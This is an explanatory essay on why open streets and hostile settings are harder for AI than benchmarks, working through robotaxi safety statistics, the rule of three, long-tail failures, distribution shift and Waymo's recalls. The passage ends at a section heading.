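# Why open streets and hostile opponents are harder for AI than controlled tasks, and how safety is argued there

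## What separates a controlled task from an unstructured environment

Engineers commonly measure an artificial intelligence (AI) system against a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The system might have to label ten thousand photographs, or spot every pedestrian in a stack of recorded drives. But much of the work people want from AI takes place in unstructured environments, where nobody can fully list or control the objects, events and actors in advance. A city street is the usual example. A battlefield is a harsher one, and it also has an opponent, a person or organisation that deliberately tries to make the system fail. A system with an excellent benchmark score can do badly in such places.

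Open streets are harder for AI than controlled tasks, but driverless taxis already run as a business in a good number of American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, offered driverless rides in 14 cities at the start of September 2026, by its own count (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). It added Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, 2026). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Its rivals are smaller. Zoox now carries passengers to and from an international airport (Williams, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*, 2026), and Tesla has a few driverless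 cars serving paying customers in Austin (The Information, *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*).

Driverless cars have spread slowly, though, and one place at a time. Waymo spent months mapping Las Vegas before it opened there. Popa found that no operator in London had permission by mid-September to sell driverless rides to the public. The first global rules for fully automated driving came only in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of its widespread use had failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

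### Five questions about a setting

The line between structured and unstructured environments is not sharp, but we can classify most settings well enough by asking five questions. Can anyone list in advance the objects and events that will turn up? Do conditions such as light, weather and layout stay constant? Are there other people or machines present that act on their own plans? Are any of them hostile? Can someone undo the system's mistakes?

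The answers to the first three questions determine how open a setting is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the closed end of the scale using what engineers call the closed-world assumption, which is that training, test and operational data all come from the same statistical distribution. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin) explains the difference by comparing home insurance with self-driving cars. A home insurer deals with a handful of known risks, such as flood and fire, and has ample records of how often each occurs and what it costs. A self-driving car's vision system has no such list. The paper mentions accidents in which a car's vision system mistook a concrete barrier for the horizon, and a truck carrying traffic lights as cargo, where a system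 can recognise every object correctly and still misread the scene.

The last difference is how much harm a mistake can do, which, like hostility, is separate from openness. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, points out that AI in the physical world has no refresh button: "You have to deal with the consequences of it." A 1% error rate is much more serious when the errors are collisions than when they are mislabelled photographs.

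Openness and hostility can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Nobody hostile, or hardly anybody | A deliberate opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Warehouse robot | Chess program |
| **Open** | Robotaxi | Drone under jamming |

A warehouse is among the most controlled physical settings. Its operator chooses the shelving, floor markings and lighting, and decides who may enter. If the robot keeps dropping one kind of box, the operator can change the box.

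An opponent alone does not make an environment unstructured. Chess is thoroughly structured even though the opponent wants the program to lose. The rules fix the pieces, the board and the legal moves, both players see everything, and losing does no harm, so a program can play as many games as needed. Amos-Binks and colleagues make the same point about Go and the strategy video game StarCraft, where the risks are known and a program can learn the answers through repetition. Chess stays structured because the rules bind the opponent too. If a rival tampers with the machine's power supply, the contest is no longer chess and belongs in the bottom right of the table.

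A game can also be an open world, depending partly on what the system playing it already knows. The same researchers count *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a game with more than 600 monsters and 100 types of item, as an open world for any player who starts without a complete model of it.

Most people a robotaxi encounters don't mean to harm it, but they may be careless, in a hurry, or doing something odd for a good reason. Waymo's examples include a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, and a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes around it are clear. A robotaxi may also encounter hostile people, since nothing keeps them off public streets.

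A drone under jamming faces both an open environment and a hostile opponent. Jamming drowns out a signal so that a receiver cannot use it, and the usual target is satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS). *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, explains that drones and ground robots typically get their overall position from GNSS or a stored map and track their movement from moment to moment with motion sensors. Without the satellite signal, the drone has to rely on the others. It cannot pull over while it does so, because it needs constant control to stay stable. In one widely used autopilot, the lowest-level controllers run 400 times a second. Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine, and the side doing it chooses when and where.

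### How a driving system works

Zhang and colleagues observe that cars, ground robots and drones share roughly the same chain of steps. A robotaxi coming up behind a cyclist, for example, gathers raw readings from its cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). It works out its position, down to the lane, usually by comparing those readings with a detailed map. It detects the cyclist, tracks her, and predicts what she may do, such as swing out around a parked van. It then plans a path and a speed, and controls the steering and brakes to follow that plan. An early mistake can pass down this chain and grow, but later steps can also filter it out. A false reading does physical harm only if comparison with the other sensors doesn't catch it and it changes what the vehicle does.

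Companies divide the work of driving differently. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, LiDAR and radar readings for quick reactions, and a second, a model trained on images and language, that interprets rare and complicated scenes. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths. The second component is too slow to control the car in real time, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so it supplies hints while the first handles immediate reactions. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo argues that a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands would be too hard to inspect. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its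 competitors build such systems.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for the field, defines driverless operation as a vehicle being on the road either empty or carrying only people who are neither driving nor standing by to take over. A person elsewhere may still help. For example, a car that stops for a large object in its lane may send its camera view to a remote assistant, who sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to continue. The car still does all the driving. If the remote person were braking and steering, SAE would call it remote driving, which it does not count as automation.

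The same document defines the operational design domain, or ODD, as the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, weather, speed and time of day. One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only within a military base, only in daylight and never above 25 miles an hour. Hodge and colleagues stress that claims about safety hold only inside the ODD. Today's robotaxis do all of the driving, but only within such limits. An ODD is in effect an attempt to make part of an open world more like a closed one. It can't exclude everything unexpected, since a car confined to certain streets in fair weather can still meet a truck full of traffic lights.

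### From a test score to performance in use

A test result shows what share of a particular set of inputs a system got right. Using that result to predict the system's future performance requires an argument, and people seldom write down its premises.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a program that tells dogs from cats to show how measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two experienced testers check it on 1,000 pictures each. One uses 100 dogs and 900 cats and measures an accuracy of 94%. The other uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. Both calculate correctly, but neither uses the mix of animals found in Germany, where the customer wants to use the program. There are about three dogs to every four cats there, so the accuracy the customer needs to know would be 90.7%.

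The example generalises. Sort everything that can happen into kinds 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *a* be the system's success rate on each kind, *q* that kind's share of the test and *p* its share of real use. Then:

test score = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + *q*₃*a*₃ + …

performance in use = *p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + *p*₃*a*₃ + …

The first sum is a reliable guide to the second only under five assumptions.

1. The test sample covers the events that matter, in something like their real proportions. A kind of event that is missing from the test has a *q* of zero, so however badly the system handles it, the score does not move. Hodge and colleagues give the case of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. It lies within the car's ODD, and the car may still never have learned it.

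2. Conditions stay the same. Both the shares and the success rates can drift after the test, as when someone trains a vision model on daytime images and then runs it at night.

3. Conditions do not depend on how the system behaves. On a real road they do, because a car that hesitates at junctions brings about situations that a smoother driver never meets. A test that replays recorded drives cannot show this. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but takes no notice of the car.

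4. Nobody picks inputs to cause failure. Wiesbrock remarks that one misclassification in 10,000 may be perfectly satisfactory. So it may, if the inputs arrive by chance. An opponent who can find that one input and present it again and again faces a system that is wrong every time.

5. The sensors, data and software are what they seem. The success rates belong to a particular piece of software fed with honest readings. If someone feeds a sensor false signals that it takes for real ones (spoofing), or has corrupted the training data or broken into the software, the score describes a system other than the one in use.

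The following sections discuss each of these assumptions, then the methods engineers use to argue for safety when the assumptions do not fully hold.

A broken assumption rarely makes a score worthless, but the damage depends on which assumption fails. When the first fails, the score can be too high or too low, and the two testers made one error each. This can be corrected if the missing information is available. Both testers would have gotten 90.7% if they had weighted their results by the real ratio of dogs to cats. When the fourth fails, the error goes in only one direction, and reweighting by past frequencies can't fix it because the opponent decides the frequencies. Even on a perfectly representative test, accuracy is limited because it counts missing a plastic bag on the road the same as missing a child.

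### Safety and security

Engineers divide these problems between safety, which deals with accidental harm, and security, which deals with intentional harm. The same mistake can fall under either. For example, a car might drive through a junction because the stop sign had faded or because a vandal had altered it. It makes sense to ask how often signs fade, but for the altered sign it is more useful to ask who would want to alter it and what they are able to do. Research has not always considered both kinds of problem together. Amos-Binks and colleagues complain that work on resisting attacks assumes a malicious actor and so overlooks the confusing scenes that occur in ordinary life without one.

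The first three assumptions mainly concern safety, and the fourth concerns security. The fifth can fail through accident or attack. Hodge and colleagues list, among ordinary faults, a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit, which produces false readings by accident. A drone also acts on false readings when an attacker sends it a counterfeit satellite signal.

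## Rare events on the road and how many miles prove safety

The first of the five assumptions, that the test covers the events that matter, depends partly on the size of the sample. For a driverless car, the most convincing test is to drive it on ordinary roads and count what goes wrong, so the sample is measured in miles. The worst events are extremely rare per mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Its estimate for the first half of 2026 was lower, at 1.02 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 7,600 years to cover the average distance driven per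 death in 2025.

A company can therefore run its cars for years without a death and still know very little about how often they will kill someone.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − *F*, and its chance for *N* miles is (1 − *F*)^*N*. When *F* is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−*FN*).

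Now suppose the car has driven *N* miles without a death. Many values of *F* could explain that, including some bad ones, because a dangerous car can be lucky for a while. The usual convention is to rule out any *F* that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

e^(−*FN*) = 0.05

so *FN* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and

*F* ≈ 3/*N*.

If an event has not happened in *N* miles, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*N* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million miles without a death therefore only rules out rates above three deaths per million miles, which is about 270 times the human rate.

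The rule also gives the number of failure-free miles needed to demonstrate a given rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated this distance for a driverless fleet trying to show that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives their answer, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The required distance increases as roads get safer, and at the death rate for early 2026 it would be about 294 million miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, points to two aerospace versions of the argument published almost a quarter of a century before *Driving to Safety*.

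The figure of 275 million miles is the best case because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles. After two, the 3 becomes 6.3 and the distance rises to roughly 578 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

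| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

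The bottom row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5% better than people, it would take 215 billion miles to have the same chance of detecting the improvement in deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and would also need other kinds of evidence.

At the time of that study, Google's whole fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had reached 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle). Its total in March was a little over 220 million, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Even at that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years.

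But 20% was only an example, and a larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. A car that truly caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would probably have no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, few enough to show that it was safer. Waymo could drive the rest of that distance in about 18 months. The calculation assumes that all those miles count as one sample.

### Whether old miles still count

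The rule of three assumes the failure rate *F* stays the same over all *N* miles. But a driverless car gets new software every few weeks or months, and its surroundings change too. Philip Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years and is one of the industry's best-known critics. In the same exchange, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he warns that every software update and every change in the operating environment "potentially invalidates previous experience".

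Taken literally, his warning means that a company loses nearly all its evidence of safety when it releases new software. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a death on its old software and 2 million on a new release. If only the new miles count, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 divided by 2 million, or 150 deaths per 100 million miles.

That is too strict for most updates, since a change to how the car picks a drop-off point probably doesn't affect its braking. But somebody has to argue this for each release, and mileage alone isn't enough to show it. Waymo pools all its software versions when it reports crash rates. It defends this by pointing out that vehicle-safety researchers also pool automatic emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Its mileage has also grown so fast that recent software accounts for most of the record. Waymo relies on a separate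 set of internal tests to approve a new release.

A new city raises a similar problem, because the mix of events changes and may include kinds that the old cities never had. So far, Waymo's cars seem to have performed well across cities. In the five areas for which Waymo publishes results, its rate of injury crashes runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate it uses for comparison runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. None of those areas gets much snow, though, and new kinds of road can still bring failures that are hard to predict from a good record on city streets. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

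Another engineer in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* exchange compares this with aviation. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been very safe, but it is hard for a regulator to judge, before a new type carries passengers, whether it will be safe too.

### The long tail

Engineers use the term "long tail" (some, including Koopman, prefer "heavy tail") for the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares studying such events to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. Even if the tickets were honestly collected, this large sample would almost certainly contain no jackpot, the outcome people most want to know about.

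Some of these events involve strange objects, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen that require drivers to give way to crossing fighter jets. More often, familiar objects appear in a new combination. A person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let them cross and then drive on. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A training set may contain thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but no examples that show this difference.

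*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, argues that the obvious remedy, which he calls drive/fail/fix, may never reach acceptable safety if the tail is heavy enough. It consists of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving some more. Its limits can be shown with two hypothetical fleets that each meet one dangerous surprise every 100,000 miles.

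Fleet A encounters ten kinds of surprises, each occurring once every million miles on average. After 10 million miles, the engineers have logged about 100 surprises and have almost certainly seen all ten kinds several times. Once they fix all ten, the surprises stop.

Fleet B has 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 10 billion miles. The engineers again log about 100 surprises in 10 million miles, but this time nearly every one is different. They fix all 100, which leaves 99,900 kinds, so the rate of surprises drops by a tenth of one percent.

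Both fleets started with the same failure rate, and both teams worked equally hard. The fleets differed in how their surprises were spread across kinds, which a company can estimate from its own log. The method goes back to the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The company divides the number of surprises whose kind appears only once in the log by the total number of surprises. This estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind not yet in the log. If 400 of 1,000 logged surprises are the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 40%.

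This works because an entry removed at random from the log can be treated as the next surprise. Its kind will be missing from the other 999 entries only if that kind appeared just once in the log, which is true for 400 of the 1,000 entries.

The 40% also limits what drive/fail/fix can achieve. If the engineers repaired every kind of surprise in that log, perfectly and without breaking anything else, they would remove about 60% of future surprises, and the other 40% or so would keep coming. The estimated remaining share would be close to zero for fleet A and close to 100% for fleet B.

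The Good-Turing estimate also has weaknesses. It assumes that the next miles will resemble the last ones. It depends on how finely engineers categorize surprises, because a broad category such as "odd vehicle" will recur far more often than a narrow one such as "truck carrying traffic lights". It also gives a harmless surprise the same weight as a lethal one.

Koopman adds that the real position may be worse than calculated, because new kinds of event keep appearing and a fix may not work. He cites Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses, which led to a recall and which extra training didn't fix. He suspects that systems trained as a single network are harder to correct once they have learned a bad behavior, though he calls this speculation.

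People who build these cars accept much of this. In Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, likens collecting every edge case to a game of Pokémon and says that it "doesn't work very well" because there are so many rare cases. But he argues that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has seen very little and still copes with most new situations by reasoning about them, so a car that understood how people behave might need far less data. If he is right, one improvement could deal with thousands of kinds of rare event at once, and the calculation for fleet B, which is based on each repair fixing exactly one kind, would be much too pessimistic.

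A car also doesn't need to understand a surprise to handle it safely, because slowing down or stopping is often enough. Crash records are the place to measure how much harm rare events do, since they include the damage from every kind of event that has occurred, common or rare.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. Through June 2026 it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which it puts at 55 fewer crashes. The counts behind the percentage are worth working out. If 55 is 94.82% of the expected number, the expected number is 58, and Waymo's cars had three. The same sum for the other main outcomes gives:

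| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and luck could have made it one or eight. The standard 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a very large effect. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists cases where it couldn't get the report as unknown, so the count could still rise a little.

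The figure of 58 depends on how Waymo builds its human benchmark. It starts with police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the human fleet, while a Waymo's collision usually involves only one Waymo. It then weights the result towards the neighbourhoods where its cars spend most of their time, because dense districts have more crashes per mile and robotaxis spend much of the day there. The count of Waymo crashes includes every one in which another road user or object touched a Waymo that was moving or stopped in traffic, whoever was at fault.

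The benchmark excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few freeway miles without a human driver. This makes the comparison fairer, since a typical freeway mile has fewer crashes than a city mile and including freeways would have lowered the human crash rate. But the 95% figure therefore applies only to surface streets, and Waymo's cars have now started using freeways.

The under-reporting correction matters most for minor injuries. Robotaxi companies must report even slight crashes to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 to correct for this raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use this correction.

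Waymo's researchers have published these methods in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and anyone can download the underlying data. But the company chose the method and has an interest in the result. Koopman warns that such comparisons can use cherry-picked baselines, for example when a company compares its own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk conditions. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood partly corrects for this, but it can't yet adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

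Another common complaint is that the average human driver is a low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with the company. The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven ones from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars, so old cars, at least, don't seem to explain much of the gap.

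### An outside count

The best independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the robotaxi companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. This meant they didn't have to guess how many crashes human drivers leave unreported.

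The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those on private property, those in which a person was driving, and some that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged that 159 were, or might have been, serious enough for someone to call the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them with no human driver.

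Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, again leaving out freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The results varied a good deal by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
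|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The apparent exception in Austin is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures now show 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

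The two studies disagree about the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco. Without its under-reporting correction, Waymo's benchmark nearly matches the rates Teoh and colleagues found in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it is more than three times as high, at about 4.6 per million miles against 1.27. This is probably because the IIHS researchers used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars operate. Waymo's version is probably the better comparison for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on the same downtown street, and the 35% is probably too low.

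In the IIHS study, researchers thought that the Waymo was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and might have been in another five. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Defenders of the technology emphasize this pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo did err, it was nearly always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

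The injury figures are low partly because nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt, which has nothing to do with driving skill. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

Results from two methods now provide strong evidence that Waymo has far fewer common crashes per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets it serves. IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Zipper made the sceptical case in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* in January 2026, before the IIHS study existed. The study doesn't address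 his other argument, that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths even if the technology does prove less dangerous. Waymo responds that cities can pursue both.

A lower overall crash rate can also hide a particular fault. Koopman argues that people will reasonably object to a car that drives negligently or shifts risk from one group to another, whatever its average crash rate. A robotaxi that passes stopped school buses is a fair example.

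### Deaths, other companies and bad days

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. News reports describe at least three deaths in crashes that involved one of its driverless cars. In San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban reported that it was the first fatal crash in the country to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that no one blamed the Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that the company says was yielding to a pedestrian, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the rider (Boing Boing, 2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being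 hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

None of these looks like a driving error by the robotaxi, but a fair comparison has to count them, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong. The IIHS data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because one death can involve several vehicles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six. If San Francisco and Tempe were the only fatal crashes up to June 2026, Waymo had two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record on deaths is promising but falls just short of the usual standard of proof, and one more fatal crash would weaken the evidence a good deal.

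Much less data is public for other companies. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major operator to release its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate because they didn't know how far its cars had driven. Waymo's results don't show how safe a rival's cars are if they use different sensors and software.

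The rule of three treats each mile as an independent trial, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for events that strike a whole fleet at once. A power cut, an earthquake or a faulty update can affect every car in a city on the same afternoon. This happened on a small scale when a blackout in San Francisco left Waymos stranded. Koopman points out that such a day could also bring more calls for help than a company's remote staff can answer. The sample size for these events is the number of emergencies, however many miles the fleet has driven. If a fleet had come through ten emergencies without harm, the same 95% standard would still allow for failure in about a quarter of future ones.

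## Streets that change and road users who respond

A driving record describes the streets as they were when the cars drove them. City streets change when snow falls or crews dig up roads, and other drivers adjust to the robotaxi in front of them. A company that treats the record as a guide to next month is assuming, not quite correctly, that conditions will stay the same and don't depend on how its own cars behave.

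### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Hodge and colleagues define the main kinds using *x* for the input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the correct answer, such as "cyclist" or "stop here".

| What changes | In symbols | On the street |
|---|---|---|
| How the inputs look (covariate shift) | *p*(*x*) changes, *p*(*y* given *x*) stays | Snow covers the lane markings, or the car moves to a new city |
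| How often things occur (label shift) | *p*(*y*) changes, *p*(*x* given *y*) stays | More people cycle |
| What an input means (concept shift) | *p*(*y* given *x*) changes, *p*(*x*) stays | A police officer overrules a green light |

The police officer is a slightly awkward example because it depends on what counts as the input. If a component sees only the traffic light, the same green light now means stop. But for a system that sees the whole junction, the officer is part of the input, and the scene is only unusual. A change in traffic law is a clearer example because the right answer changes while every image stays the same.

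More cyclists can lower a system's accuracy even if it handles each cyclist as well as before. Suppose a car responds correctly to 99.9% of the vehicles it meets and 99% of the cyclists. At first, cyclists account for 5,000 of its 100,000 encounters. It makes 95 mistakes with vehicles and 50 with cyclists, 145 in all, so its accuracy is 99.855%. Then the city opens new cycle lanes, and cyclists account for 25,000 of the next 100,000 encounters. The car now makes 75 mistakes with vehicles and 250 with cyclists. Its mistakes have more than doubled to 325, although its accuracy has dropped only to 99.675%.

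As with the cats and dogs, a company that knew the new mix could have predicted those 325 mistakes. But if it has never tested its cars in snow, it can't predict their mistakes there, because it has no success rate to use in the calculation. And when the meaning of an input changes, collecting more of the old data may even do harm, since all of it supports the old answer.

### Driving models in unfamiliar cities

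A new city can bring all three changes at once. Many researchers test driving models on nuScenes, a public collection of short recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. They usually train and test on a mix of both cities, so, as *CityGen* (2026) points out, the tests don't measure how a model would do in a city it has never seen.

In one experiment in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained SparseDrive, a published driving model, on Boston alone and tested it in Boston and Singapore. They measured how far its planned paths strayed from those the human drivers had taken. The average error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore. Letting the model adjust itself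 during the test recovered between a tenth and a third of the lost precision.

The transfer was hard because Singapore drives on the left and the model had learned from at most a few hours of Boston traffic. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports far worse results for three systems that learned to drive in one simulated town and then faced four others, where their average success rates were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%. The system with the lowest success rate collided at less than half the speed of the other two, an important difference that a ranking by completed trips would have missed.

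Such figures are weak evidence about Waymo's cars, because the company maps and tests in a new city first. Adapting a driving policy to a new city may not even require demonstrations from local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, where they did substantially better than the originals.

### Floods and closed lanes

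Conditions also change within a familiar city. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, and kept going. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which a later section covers, would not have been enough here, because the car recognised the hazard but responded wrongly.

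That day, Waymo limited the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent fix. Flooding was still a problem in November. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

Road works have been harder to deal with. The ramp-closure incidents behind Waymo's June recall began in Phoenix in April, when its cars entered planned freeway construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software did not recognise the construction zone,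 gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. By June 29, every driverless Waymo had new software.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, but the state was worried about the people working in the closed lanes.

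These events support Koopman's warning that a fix may not work. Construction zones vary, and software that handles a closed ramp may not handle a gap in a line of cones. The seven cars on May 18 also show that a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone steps in.

### Why replayed drives mislead

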